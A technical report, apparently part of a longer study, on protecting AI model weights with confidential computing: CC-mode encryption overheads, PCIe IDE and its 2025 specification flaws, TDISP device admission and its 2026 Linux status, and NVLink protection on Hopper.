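If an operator loads 1 TB of weights onto eight GPUs, 125 GB each, the load takes 2.4 seconds at 51.6 GB/s per GPU, 12.5 seconds at 10 GB/s and 36 seconds at 3.5 GB/s. These times assume that all eight sessions run at full speed at once and that storage can supply 80 GB/s. If storage is slower, encryption may add no time. Even a 36-second load is short for a server that then runs for days with the weights in GPU memory.

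Offloading takes much more time. Some training programs save GPU memory by keeping the optimizer state in host memory and fetching it for each update. At 12 bytes per weight, the optimizer state for a model with 70 billion weights takes up 840 GB, or 105 GB for each of eight GPUs. Fetching it and sending it back takes about 21 seconds per update at 10 GB/s, compared with 4 seconds at 51.6 GB/s. Over 100,000 updates, the difference is almost 20 days, unless the program can do some of the copying while it computes.

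Operators who run trained models may also keep part of the weights in host memory, or move stored attention values there when a conversation is idle. Asad and Grunseid advise against both in CC mode. CC mode also slows traffic to other servers because it blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets a network card read GPU memory directly. The data has to go through host memory instead, at roughly a tenth of the speed of a ConnectX-8 card.

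Unified memory performs worst. When a GPU using it needs a page from host memory, the GPU stops and waits for the driver to send the page. Yang and colleagues compared GPU kernels using unified memory with the same kernels run after ordinary copies with CC mode off. With unified memory, the kernels took 5.3 times as long on average without CC mode and 189 times as long with it. Yang and Jog later traced much of the slowdown to the encryption of these pages, which happens inside the Linux kernel, 4 KB at a time, at only about 1.3 GB/s. A newer OpenSSL doesn't help because the Linux kernel doesn't use OpenSSL.

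### CUDA graphs and copy workers

Since each launch has a fixed overhead, the most effective remedy is to send fewer commands. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of kernels that the CPU can start with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a program that imitates a language model generating one token for each of eight requests, using about 181 kernel launches. When the CPU launched every kernel separately, CC mode increased the time from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. With the whole step in one graph, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

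The paper proposes estimating the increase in time by multiplying the number of launches by 12 microseconds. For the paper's own test, this predicts an increase of 2.2 milliseconds, but the actual increase was 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per launch. The 12-microsecond figure is therefore better treated as a minimum, as the paper also recommends.

Real systems rarely fit a whole step into one graph. Asad and Grunseid estimate that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, still sends about 185 commands per step because it splits the graph at every attention layer. Programmers can also merge several kernels into one. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this helped up to a point, but merging everything into a single kernel was not the fastest because the first launch of a new kernel takes much longer than later ones.

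A different delay occurs after each token. The GPU sends the token back to the CPU, where a scheduler prepares the next step. Normally the scheduler requests this copy and carries on with other work. In CC mode the CPU must take part in the copy, and Verma and Drean explain that the request can block the scheduler until the copy finishes. The GPU then sits idle waiting for the next step, even though the token is only a few bytes.

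The solution is to hand the copy to a separate worker thread, which can wait without holding up the scheduler. NVIDIA has done this in TensorRT-LLM, its own serving program, and in a modified version of SGLang, another popular one. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on one B200, a worker thread reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as with CC mode off. TensorRT-LLM also replaces some pinned memory with pageable memory in CC mode. Developers have to make these changes in each serving program, which works against NVIDIA's goal of letting existing code run unchanged. A customer's slowdown can depend as much on the version of the serving program as on the GPU.

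### Encrypting pages ahead of time

Another approach is to encrypt data before the GPU needs it. NVIDIA's counters make this difficult because a page that the CPU encrypts for one position in the transfer order can't be used at any other. *PipeLLM* predicts the order. When the prediction is wrong, it has to either send dummy transfers to advance the counter or discard the ciphertext. Yang and Jog report overhead of up to 8.3% from the dummy transfers.

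The proposed LÆGIS design removes the dependence on order for unified memory. The GPU and the CPU each keep a table with a separate vector for each 2 MB block of memory. Each vector combines a unique 19-bit block number with a 77-bit value that starts at random and increases with use. The CPU can then encrypt pages in any order and send the block number along so the GPU can look up the right vector. The table takes up 8 MB in each stack of GPU memory, where it doesn't need to be encrypted.

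On a real H100, Yang and Jog found that the CPU driver thread responsible for unified memory was idle 87% of the time on average. LÆGIS uses this idle time to encrypt pages the GPU has already requested, then others it may need.

In tests with 16 programs, LÆGIS made execution 2.22 times as fast on average as unified memory in CC mode today, and 3.13 times as fast in the best case. When the driver also fetched neighboring pages more aggressively, the average rose to 2.74. These results come from a simulator that used timings from the H100 but modeled a much smaller GPU with 8 GB of memory, and none of the programs was a complete large language model. Operators can't install LÆGIS on existing servers because it needs a GPU copy engine that can look up vectors in the table. LÆGIS also wouldn't speed up the ordinary copies that usually load weights.

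## PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption

When the CPU encrypts data for a GPU in software, copies run at about 10 GB/s over a link that can carry 64 GB/s. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) moves the encryption into circuits at both ends of the PCIe connection, which can run at the link's full speed. PCI-SIG, the industry group behind the PCIe standard, added IDE to PCIe 5.0 in late 2020 and to PCIe 6.0 in early 2022, according to *Protecting Data over PCIe & CXL in Cloud Computing* (Neustadter, 2022). IDE is optional and works only if the ports at both ends support it.

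### Inside a protected packet

A PCIe port handles outgoing data in layers. The transaction layer builds a packet from a header and the data. The data link layer adds a sequence number and a checksum, and resends any packet that arrives damaged. The physical layer turns the result into electrical signals. IDE sits between the transaction layer and the data link layer (Goncalves, 2023, *Introducing PCIe's Integrity and Data Encryption Feature (IDE)*), so connectors, cables and retimers (chips that clean up the signal on long routes) handle only ciphertext. At the receiving end, the data link layer repairs errors from ordinary noise before IDE checks a packet, so a failed check probably means tampering or faulty hardware.

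IDE uses AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. It encrypts only the data, while the authentication tag covers the whole packet (Ying, 2021, *Why IDE Security Technology for PCIe and CXL?*).

| Part of the packet | Can a listener read it? | Does the tag cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data, such as weights | No | Yes |
| Header: packet type, length, address | Yes, unless the ports hide part of it | Yes |
| IDE prefix: stream, key set, flags | Yes | Yes |
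| Data link layer's sequence number and checksum | Yes | No |

The prefix is a short label in front of the packet. It identifies the stream (the encrypted connection between two ports) and one of two key sets, so the receiver must read it before decrypting the packet. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Age Solution For Data Integrity And Authenticity*, one flag in the prefix shows whether a tag comes with the packet, and another, the T bit, marks packets from a TEE.

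The header stays readable mainly because switches need the address to forward the packet. PCIe 6.0 has an optional feature, partial header encryption, that hides the parts of a memory request's header that switches don't need. *STREAM ROUTING AND IDE ENHANCEMENTS FOR PCIE* (Harriman, 2021), an Intel patent application, proposes letting switches route by stream number instead of by address, so that ports could encrypt more of the header. Even then, a listener could see when packets pass and roughly how large they are.

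### Keeping packets in order

PCIe sorts packets into three classes. Posted requests are mostly writes, which need no reply. Non-posted requests are mostly reads, and completions are the replies to them. When a GPU fetches weights from host memory, it sends non-posted requests and the weights come back in completions.

IDE treats each class of packet in each direction as a separate sub-stream. Each class has its own key and counter, according to a patent application on USPTO.report. PCIe lets writes overtake reads to prevent deadlock, so if all packets shared one counter, the receiver would reject a legitimate write that had overtaken a read. Separate counters avoid this and still expose any deletion, replay or swap within a class.

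The per-class counters don't protect the order between classes. Suppose a GPU writes its results to host memory, and the CPU then reads a status register on the GPU to check whether the job has finished. If an attacker held back the write but let the reply through, the CPU would see "finished" and use the old data in memory. IDE therefore has an additional counter for posted requests, which Soni (2021) discusses in *Verification of Integrity and Data Encryption(IDE) for PCIe Devices*. The sender includes a count of its recent writes with each reply, and the receiver compares it with the number of writes that have arrived.

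If any of these checks fails, the stream enters an "insecure" state and its keys become invalid, so the two ends must set up new ones. Anyone who can corrupt a packet in transit and recompute its checksum, which requires no secret, can therefore interrupt the connection. Intel (2023), in a guide for device makers, says the security model does not require protection against denial of service.

### Bandwidth overhead

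Intel's *Throughput for Posted Writes* counts 20 bytes of overhead on an ordinary packet with a 12-byte header. IDE adds a 4-byte prefix and a 12-byte (96-bit) tag. To save bandwidth, up to eight packets of the same sub-stream can share one tag, which travels with the last of them. This is called aggregation, and with eight packets it reduces the tag's share to 1.5 bytes per packet.

For packets with 256 bytes of data on a 16-lane Gen5 link, which carries 63 GB/s after line coding, the figures are:

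| | Bytes on the link per packet | Share that is data | Data rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No IDE | 276 | 92.8% | 58.4 GB/s |
| IDE, one tag per packet | 292 | 87.7% | 55.2 GB/s |
| IDE, one tag per eight packets | 281.5 | 90.9% | 57.3 GB/s |

IDE thus reduces the data rate by 5.5% without aggregation and 2.0% with it. With aggregation, most of the reduction comes from the prefix, which every packet needs. Neither figure includes the optional plaintext checksum that ports can send with the tag. Both figures also vary with header and packet size. Writes to high memory addresses need a 16-byte header, which lowers the payload share without IDE to 91.4%, the figure in Synopsys' *Understanding Bandwidth*. The reduction from IDE is much larger for small packets. If a CPU returned data to the GPU in 64-byte pieces, IDE would reduce the data rate by 16% without aggregation and 6% with it. PCIe 6.0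 packs packets into fixed-size blocks, so its percentages differ somewhat.

Aggregation also adds delay because the receiver has to wait for the shared tag, and eight such packets take about 36 nanoseconds to arrive over a Gen5 link. This delay hardly matters when a GPU loads a weight shard, but it could matter for short control messages. These figures are calculated limits, and a real chip may lose more, but even the worst 256-byte case is more than five times as fast as the software path.

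### Setting up and replacing keys

IDE's circuits need keys from somewhere. They come over SPDM, a protocol by which two devices authenticate each other and agree on session keys. In Intel's guide, a trusted component on the host, the TEE security manager, does the host's part of the work:

1. It opens an SPDM session with the device through a mailbox in the device's PCIe registers. The device sends its certificate and measurements of its firmware, and the two sides agree on keys for the session.
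2. It sends the device the link keys inside that session, in messages called KEY_PROG. It also loads matching keys into the root port, the CPU's end of the PCIe connection.
3. It sends SET_K_GO messages, which tell the device to start using the keys. Once software has also set an enable bit at the port, the stream becomes secure.

The hypervisor carries messages to and from the mailbox, but it sees only ciphertext once the session exists. Each key set contains six keys, one for each of the three sub-streams in each direction, and a stream has room for two sets. To change keys without stopping traffic, the security manager loads the idle set and the sender flips the key bit in the prefix. The receiver discards the old set when it detects the flipped bit.

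A busy stream occasionally needs a new key. A key that encrypts 64 GB/s in one direction lasts about 28 hours under the cautious limit used earlier for NVLink, which caps an attacker's advantage at 2^-32.

### A GPU behind a switch

Many servers put a PCIe switch between the CPU and several devices. Suppose a GPU and a network card share a switch, and the CPU sends the GPU a weight shard.

Link IDE encrypts traffic hop by hop. Each physical link has its own stream, so the switch decrypts the shard and encrypts it again for the GPU. An attacker who controls the switch can read the weights, or change them and compute valid tags for the changed version.

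Selective IDE protects traffic end to end, from the CPU's port to the GPU's port, and the switch forwards packets that it can't decrypt. This is the better choice for protecting a model because it leaves the switch outside the trust boundary. The switch must still support passing these streams through. Linux code on Patchwork includes a flag for ports that can do this, and an older switch may lack the feature.

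Link and selective streams can run side by side, and Goncalves reports that a port's registers have room for 8 link streams and 256 selective ones. For each packet, the sender checks whether the destination matches a selective stream. If not, it uses the default selective stream, or the link stream if there is no default. If neither exists, it sends the packet in plaintext. A mistake in the address settings could therefore send weights over the link unencrypted. Intel's guide requires devices to detect later changes to these settings that could affect security, and to drop the stream in response. This helps against tampering, but not if the settings were wrong from the start.

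By default, traffic between the GPU and the network card goes through the CPU, even though both devices share a switch. Each device has a stream to the CPU, which decrypts the GPU's packets and encrypts them again for the card. Intel's guide also describes a direct stream between two devices, which avoids this detour but requires both devices to support it.

### Three flaws in the specification

On December 9, 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published a warning about three flaws that four Intel employees had found in the IDE specification. An attacker with physical or low-level access to the link could use them to make a receiver accept old or incorrect data (CERT/CC, *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification*, 2025). The Hacker News lists PCI-SIG's names for the flaws.

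CVE-2025-9612, "Forbidden IDE Reordering", lets an attacker reorder encrypted packets without the receiver detecting it. Each sub-stream's counter should detect a swap within its own class, so the flaw presumably involves reordering packets from different classes, as in the example of the GPU's results and its status reply.

CVE-2025-9613, "Completion Timeout Redirection", concerns the number that matches a reply to its request. PCIe documents also call this number a tag, but it is unrelated to the authentication tag. If a reply takes too long, the requester stops waiting and may use the same number for another request. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation*, the requester can then mistake the late reply for the answer to the new request. An attacker could cause this by delaying genuine packets.

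CVE-2025-9614, "Delayed Posted Redirection", can occur when a device passes from one user to another. If the ports don't clear old packets and change the keys properly, a write from the previous user's session can take effect in the next user's. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) warns that this could give unintended access to data across trusted domains.

None of the three flaws reveals a key or decrypts a recorded packet, so they mainly threaten integrity. They let an attacker make genuine data arrive at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Confidentiality is at risk if the data arrives somewhere the attacker controls, such as a CVM rented on the same machine. AMD mentions possible loss of confidentiality for 9613 and 9614, but only of integrity for 9612. All three look like poor tools for stealing a complete set of weights, since each would probably expose stray packets rather than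 a continuous stream.

The severity ratings for the three flaws differ more than the descriptions do. On the usual ten-point scale, AMD and Intel (2025) rate all three at 1.8 (low) under version 4.0 of the scoring system, and Intel also rates them at 3.0 (low) under the older version 3.1. The official record for 9612, MITRE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025), includes a rating of 5.1 (medium) under version 3.1 from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. For 9613, a page from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9613* (2025), lists 6.5 (medium).

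Intel and CISA both rate the impact of 9612 on confidentiality and integrity as low, but they disagree about how hard the attack is. Intel assumes that it is complex and that the attacker already has high privileges on the machine, while CISA assumes neither. Intel's assumption about privileges makes sense for an ordinary computer but not for confidential computing, where the suspected attacker is the operator, who already has those privileges. Removing only that assumption raises Intel's version 3.1 score from 3.0 to 4.0, the bottom of the medium range. Intel is probably right that the attack is complex. SecurityWeek's *Intel, AMD Processors Affected by PCIe Vulnerabilities* suggests that such flaws may interest sophisticated attackers who want stealthy access to a particular target.

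PCI-SIG responded with a draft change to the specification, "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement" (a TLP is a transaction layer packet). According to CERT/CC, the change will become part of versions 6.5 and 7.1, and makers of PCIe 5.0 hardware can also apply it. CERT/CC also tells manufacturers to follow a separate erratum for PCIe 6.0, and expects firmware and hardware updates.

Vendors have published little about fixes. Intel lists Xeon 6 processors with performance cores as affected and refers customers to written guidance for each flaw. For 9614, it also recommends the first production release of TDX Connect, its system for attaching devices to CVMs. Intel expected that release with version 2.1 of its TDX software. AMD thinks its EPYC 9005 processors may be affected. It promised more information in its bulletin, but the bulletin mentions no fix and lists no revisions after the original of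 December 9, 2025.

CERT/CC lists NVIDIA as not affected but gives no reason. NVIDIA's customers may still be exposed, because the other end of an IDE stream is often an Intel or AMD processor. The Xeon 6767P servers in Asad and Grunseid's tests have a CPU from the affected family. The flaws don't affect the software encryption measured in those tests, and would matter only if the operator switched to IDE.

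### An encrypted link to an untrusted device

IDE protects data between two ports but does not verify the device behind either one. If an attacker replaced the GPU with a device that could complete the key exchange, IDE would encrypt the weights and deliver them to that device. SPDM supplies the evidence for attestation but does not evaluate it. In Intel's guide, the CVM evaluates it after the encrypted stream is established, so a working stream does not show that the CVM has accepted the device. The CVM checks, for instance, that the certificate leads back to an authority it trusts and that the measurements match the manufacturer's latest published values.

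IDE also does not isolate users from one another. One stream can carry packets for both ordinary virtual machines and CVMs. The T bit only marks which packets belong to CVMs, so the CPU and the device have to enforce the separation.

IDE alone does not remove the bounce buffer, because the processor still blocks the GPU from accessing the confidential VM's private memory. An operator who enabled only IDE would encrypt the same weights twice, with no gain in speed.

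## How TDISP admits a GPU to a confidential virtual machine

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential virtual machine inspect a GPU, accept it, and then allow it to read and write private memory directly. The GPU no longer needs a bounce buffer, and the CPU no longer has to encrypt the data in software. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes TDISP as an optional addition to the PCIe standard that took almost two years to develop.

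TDISP depends on SPDM, which authenticates the device and supplies keys, and on IDE, which protects the packets on the wire. TDISP itself controls which virtual machine a GPU belongs to, whether anyone can still change the GPU's settings, and when it may use private memory. A GPU with a valid certificate and an encrypted link can't read a CVM's private memory until the CVM has accepted it through TDISP.

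### Who takes part

The confidential virtual machine (CVM) decides whether to trust the GPU. A security manager on the CPU side enforces that decision, and another inside the GPU protects the GPU's settings. The host, which includes the hypervisor, does most of the setup, although the CVM doesn't trust it.

AMD implements the CPU's security manager as firmware on a separate coprocessor, while Intel and Arm implement it as software that runs in a protected mode of the CPU, according to Williams's summary of new Linux code, *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*. Intel's software is the TDX module.

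TDISP assigns "device interfaces" to virtual machines. An interface can be a whole device or a virtual function, which is a slice of a device that one virtual machine can use as its own (Intel, 2022). NVIDIA's CC mode assigns whole GPUs, so in the examples here the interface is the GPU.

The host carries messages between the two security managers through the GPU's mailbox, as it does when they set up IDE. One command can take several such exchanges, AMD (2023) explains in a white paper on SEV-TIO, its version of TDISP. Once the SPDM session exists, the host can delay or discard the messages but can't read or forge them.

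### The admission sequence

Intel calls its version TDX Connect. In its architecture specification, Intel (2025) describes the following sequence:

1. **Authenticate.** The host sees from the GPU's registers that it supports TDISP and asks the CPU's security manager to open an SPDM session. The GPU sends its certificates and signed measurements of its firmware. The security manager keeps a SHA-384 digest of them (a short fingerprint), and the host keeps the full documents.
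2. **Encrypt the link.** The security manager installs keys for a selective IDE stream at both ends of the connection.
3. **Assign the GPU as an untrusted device.** The host may not know whether the virtual machine supports TDISP, so it starts with an ordinary assignment. The CVM can then discover the feature and ask for a private one.
4. **Lock.** The host finishes configuring the GPU, and the CPU's security manager sends LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST. The GPU's security manager checks the settings and freezes them. The host also prepares the mappings through which the CVM and GPU will reach each other's memory, but these stay inactive.
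5. **Check the report.** The GPU returns an interface report, which describes its locked settings. The host passes this report to the CVM with the certificates and measurements. The CVM computes digests of these documents, and the CPU's security manager compares them with its own.
6. **Accept.** If the CVM is satisfied, it accepts the mappings and the security manager activates them.
7. **Start.** The CVM asks for the GPU to start, and the security manager sends START_INTERFACE_REQUEST. The GPU can now access private memory.

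AMD's order differs slightly at the end. The CVM finishes setting up the GPU's memory access after the GPU has started.

Matching digests prove only that the host delivered the documents unaltered. The CVM, or a remote service acting for it, must still decide whether to trust their contents. The measurements may also be out of date, because the host can reuse those from the original connection. Intel therefore lets the CVM send a random number and ask for new measurements, which the GPU signs together with that number.

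The signature also protects against some attacks from inside the GPU. If a compromised component controlled the SPDM session but not the GPU's signing key, it could send false measurements but couldn't sign them. Intel gives the CVM the full signed record for this reason.

When the GPU fetches part of a weight shard from the CVM's memory, it sends a read request over IDE with the T bit set, which marks the request as coming from a TEE. The CPU's PCIe port decrypts and authenticates the request and passes it to the IOMMU, the hardware that translates and checks the addresses devices use. For requests with the T bit set, Intel's IOMMU uses tables that only the TDX module can configure. If the tables permit the access, the memory controller decrypts the weights and the port sends them to the GPU over IDE, without any CPU core having to encrypt or copy them.

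Direct access also enlarges the trust boundary. With a bounce buffer, the GPU can read only the pages that the CVM shares. On Intel, an accepted GPU uses the same private page tables as the CVM's processor cores. A GPU with compromised firmware could therefore presumably read any secret in the CVM's memory, such as a key for stored checkpoints. AMD lets the CVM specify page tables for the GPU, which might allow narrower access. The wider access matters less for the weights, since the GPU needs its own shard in plaintext anyway.

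### Four states and their triggers

The GPU's security manager tracks the interface's state. AMD and Intel describe the same four states, although AMD shortens some names.

| State | What is possible | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The host can change settings. The GPU can work as an ordinary device but can't use private memory. | A lock request leads to CONFIG_LOCKED. |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | The CVM can inspect the frozen settings. The GPU can't read or write host memory. | A start request leads to RUN, and a stop request to CONFIG_UNLOCKED. A forbidden change leads to ERROR. |
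| RUN | The GPU and the CVM can exchange private data. The settings stay frozen. | A stop request leads to CONFIG_UNLOCKED. A forbidden change or other security fault leads to ERROR. |
| ERROR | The GPU must not reveal private data, and it rejects memory requests from the CVM. | A stop request leads to CONFIG_UNLOCKED. |

A GPU can't go straight from ERROR back to RUN. The security manager first has to return it to CONFIG_UNLOCKED, and the GPU has to erase any private data before entering that state. The CVM can then ask to lock, check and accept it again. Manufacturers can add their own triggers for ERROR, and Intel also lets them decide how the CVM learns that a GPU has failed.

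TDISP also has an error reply, TDISP_ERROR, for failed requests. *Verification of PCIe's TDISP for Device Interface Security* (Makhija, 2025) lists mismatched random numbers and an insecure IDE stream among its causes.

The host can take a GPU away from a CVM at any time, for instance when the virtual machine has crashed. It does this through the CPU's security manager, which sends STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST, and the GPU finishes or discards packets still in transit. When the CVM itself releases the GPU, it should check the GPU's state with the security manager rather than rely on the host to confirm the release. Intel warns that the CVM could otherwise reuse memory while the GPU still has access to it.

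### A host tries to move a locked GPU

The CPU controls a GPU by writing to memory addresses set by the GPU's base address registers. Suppose a CVM has locked a GPU and read in its interface report that its registers are in address range A. Before the CVM accepts the GPU, a malicious host remaps the GPU to range B and maps its own device to range A. If this worked, the CVM would send commands, and possibly private data, to the attacker's device.

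TDISP blocks the move because locking the GPU freezes its base address registers, along with other settings. When the host rewrites these registers, the GPU enters the ERROR state. The start request can't succeed in that state, so the CVM never begins to use the GPU. The host can unlock the GPU and lock it again at range B, but this produces a new report that the CVM has to check and accept, so the host only causes a delay.

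The host could redirect the CVM's accesses to the GPU by changing the CPU's mapping, without altering the GPU itself. AMD handles this with a table that records the owner of every page of memory. Each entry has a "validated" bit, which AMD's security processor sets at the CVM's request once the CVM has checked the GPU's addresses. If the hypervisor alters the entry, the hardware clears the bit, which the hypervisor can't set again, and the CVM's next access causes an exception.

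A third option is to arrange the addresses wrongly before the lock. The lock preserves the bad arrangement, but the interface report can reveal it. AMD says the report can help a CVM detect address ranges that are out of order, have gaps or lead to a different device. The CVM needs the lock as well as the report, because a report on settings that could still change would prove very little.

Intel also protects accesses from the GPU to the CVM. The GPU and the CVM's cores use the same private page tables, so the host can't map one address to different memory locations for the two.

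### What works in late 2026

There is little evidence of TDISP working on NVIDIA GPUs. Much of the public progress is in Linux, which needs new code both on the host and inside the CVM.

| Component | Documented status |
|---|---|
| Shared Linux framework for TDISP | Merged for Linux 6.19, December 2025 |
| AMD: link encryption on the host | Merged for Linux 6.19, December 2025 |
| AMD: lock and accept inside the CVM | Posted for review, February 2026 |
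| Intel: link encryption on the host | Posted for review, March 2026 |
| Arm: lock and accept inside the CVM | Fourth request for comments, April 2026 |
| Intel: base software device for TDX | Merged into a development branch, May 2026 |
| NVIDIA: TDISP on Blackwell | Announced with conditions, August 2025 |
| NVIDIA: bounce buffers | In production at several cloud providers |

Developers may have merged some of the posted patches since then. Customers still need matching firmware and a matching GPU driver to use the merged code.

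*PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026), a set of patches for AMD processors, lists four phases of the Linux work: link encryption, locking and accepting, direct memory access, and device attestation. Only link encryption was part of the merge that the kernel project's automated tracker recorded on December 6, 2025 (pr-tracker-bot, 2025). Williams describes the TDISP operations in that release as "skeleton support". He also explains that Linux on the host doesn't install the IDE keys itself because a CVM doesn't trust the host and needs a security manager that it can ask to certify the device.

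Kardashevskiy's patches let a user inside the CVM lock and accept a device by writing to a file named "lock", then to one named "accept". The user then loads the device's driver. The patches also stop Linux from forcing accepted devices to use SWIOTLB, its pool of shared pages. Attestation comes two phases later, so someone using only these patches could accept a GPU without checking its certificates or firmware, gaining speed but losing much of the protection.

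Intel's TDX Connect is behind its original Linux schedule. Williams expected the other manufacturers' link encryption in the release after 6.19. In March 2026, Xu (2026, *PCI/TSM*) was aiming for version 7.1, one release later, and called even that "quite aggressive". Gao (2026, *coco/tdx-host*) then added a virtual device that lets Linux communicate with the TDX module. This groundwork doesn't assign any GPUs.

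Intel's documents were also unfinished. Intel (2026) still marked the interface between the CVM and the hypervisor as a draft in February. The June 2025 architecture specification contains a note between its editors about whether the tenant or the hypervisor is responsible for attestation, even though the same document assigns device verification to the CVM.

A 2.0 version number does not guarantee that a TDX server supports TDISP. Intel presents TDX 2.0 as the version that adds trusted device access. The server that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026 ran version 2.0.14 of the TDX module, but they report that the hardware and driver support for TDISP was "not yet shipping on this stack".

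Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is at a similar or earlier stage. *ARM CCA Device Assignment support* (2025), a patch series mostly by Aneesh Kumar K.V of Arm, used a temporary interface that would change once Arm updated its specification. By April 2026, *coco/TSM* had added checks on the digests of the certificates, measurements and interface report. The series allows direct memory access only after attestation succeeds, which is a safer order than AMD's phases. It was still a request for comments on the design and had not yet been proposed for merging.

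NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about whether Blackwell GPUs can use TDISP and IDE yet. In one part of their August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur present the two as an alternative to bounce buffers for customers with a compatible CPU and supported firmware and drivers. Near the end, they say that B100 and B200 systems can use the method "in the future". NVIDIA's release notes from the same month support the second statement, since they list single-GPU mode on the B200 "with a Bounce Buffer".

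A year later, bounce buffers were still in use. NVIDIA's release notes for an August 3 driver, *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026), include a fix for CC modes that rely on them. *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*, a joint Intel and NVIDIA article by Ferron-Jones and Middleton, reports that Alibaba, ByteDance, Google and Oracle run such systems in production. It describes Xeon 6 processors and NVIDIA's confidential computing as "architecturally prepared" for TDX Connect once the software matures.

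A customer renting a confidential Blackwell GPU in late 2026 should therefore assume it uses a bounce buffer. A supplier that promises TDISP should be able to name the combination of CPU, firmware, host kernel, CVM kernel and GPU driver that supports it. The CVM can check that TDISP is working by reading the interface's state from the CPU's security manager. The state should be RUN.

### How much faster direct access could be

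The manufacturers say direct access can improve performance but don't give a figure. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that it is faster because it removes the shared memory and the copying, while AMD says only that it has the potential to improve performance. Asad and Grunseid expect it to reduce the overhead of the bounce buffer but didn't measure the reduction.

Earlier figures allow a rough estimate. Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 GB/s for an unencrypted copy to a B200. If IDE reduces this by 2%, as calculated above for eight packets per tag, about 50 GB/s remains. That is five times the 10 GB/s of software encryption. For two examples from the section on bounce buffers, the times would be:

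| Task on eight GPUs | Software encryption | TDISP and IDE, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Load 1 TB of weights | 12.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Fetch and return 840 GB of optimizer state | 21 seconds | about 4 seconds |

Offloading is a much stronger reason to change hardware than saving ten seconds when a server starts. Software encryption can add about 20 days over 100,000 updates, and direct access would avoid nearly all of that delay. This estimate assumes that the CPU's memory and the eight PCIe links can all run at full speed together, which still needs testing on a real server.

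The effect on small operations is harder to predict. A kernel launch on a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer in CC mode, and the groups that measured such delays disagree about the cause. If NVIDIA's driver kept its encrypted command channel under TDISP, much of this delay might remain, and programs that launch many kernels would still need CUDA graphs.

TDISP could also restore GPUDirect RDMA, which CC mode blocks. Asad and Grunseid note that the platform would have to support TDISP for both the GPU and the network card. TDISP wouldn't speed up NVLink traffic between GPUs, because it applies only to PCIe devices.

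## NVLink and NVSwitch protection from Hopper to Rubin

TDISP and IDE work only for PCIe devices, so NVIDIA had to develop separate protection for NVLink. It has changed the design with each GPU generation. Eight Hopper GPUs that share a CVM exchange data over NVLink in plaintext. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic, and NVIDIA advertises the same for all 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack.

| Mode | GPUs in one trusted environment | CPU–GPU traffic | NVLink traffic | Must the customer trust NVSwitch? |
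|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-GPU CC mode, Hopper and Blackwell | 1 | Encrypted | None | No |
| Protected PCIe mode, Hopper | 8 | Encrypted | Plaintext | Yes |
| Multi-GPU CC mode, Blackwell | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted | No |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, as announced | 72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | NVIDIA doesn't say |

### Hopper's Protected PCIe mode

Protected PCIe mode exists only for air-cooled HGX servers with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitch chips. The operator has to assign all of them to a single CVM, so no other customer's traffic passes through the switches. The mode encrypts PCIe traffic, using bounce buffers, but does not encrypt data on NVLink.

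It does keep the host's software away from that data. NVSwitch chips forward packets along routes set by a program called Fabric Manager. According to Nertney (2026), in *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing*, Fabric Manager runs inside the CVM on Hopper, so the customer controls the routes. *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, includes a log from such a machine. In the log, the virtual machine tries to start four third-generation NVSwitch chips, which appear as its own PCIe devices.

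NVIDIA writes in its announcement of the mode's general release that the attestation measurements include the configuration of both the GPUs and the switches. A customer can therefore detect a switch with the wrong firmware or settings before sending any weights. These measurements would not reveal a tap on the wires between genuine chips.

NVIDIA's monitoring tool could mislead a customer about the mode. In an example from Nertney's guide, the tool displays "CC State: OFF" and, on the next line, "Multi-GPU Mode: Protected PCIe". A customer might conclude from the first line alone that the GPUs had no protection, or from the second alone that everything was protected.

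The mode also limits what programs can do. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, the only supported library for communication between GPUs is NVIDIA's own NCCL. GPUs can't exchange data directly over PCIe, and separate processes can't share GPU memory through CUDA's usual mechanism. These limits have little effect on standard training programs that already use NCCL, but custom communication code may need changes.

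### NVIDIA's reasons for leaving NVLink in plaintext

A user asked in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, another thread on the forum, whether a physical attack could expose NVLink data on Hopper. The reply confirmed that it could, but gave three reasons why the attack would be difficult and said that NVIDIA had accepted the risk because customers wanted speed.

The first obstacle is that NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to find an analyzer that can decode it. The reply only assumes that such analyzers are scarcer than PCIe ones, but this is plausible, and the scarcity should stop a dishonest technician with a modest budget. A proprietary format is still much weaker protection than a key, which is specific to one session on one machine, because anyone who works out how NVLink encodes data can use that knowledge on every Hopper server. The attacker can also record the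 traffic first and decode it later. NVIDIA and its suppliers presumably have NVLink test equipment, which a state could try to steal or copy, and every Hopper GPU on the market contains a working NVLink receiver to study.

The second obstacle is the circuit board, whose wiring the attacker would probably have to modify to insert a monitor. Nertney's guide shows 18 NVLink connections between each GPU and the switches. If a GPU spreads its traffic evenly, a tap on one connection gets about 6% of it, in fragments from all over the model. To record a whole model during fully sharded training, the attacker would need to tap all 18 connections of one GPU, in both directions. That is hard in a working data center but easier at a factory or repair shop, where the attacker has time and can replace the entire board. The GPU modules also plug into the baseboard through connectors, so an attacker could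 insert an interposer there without cutting any wiring.

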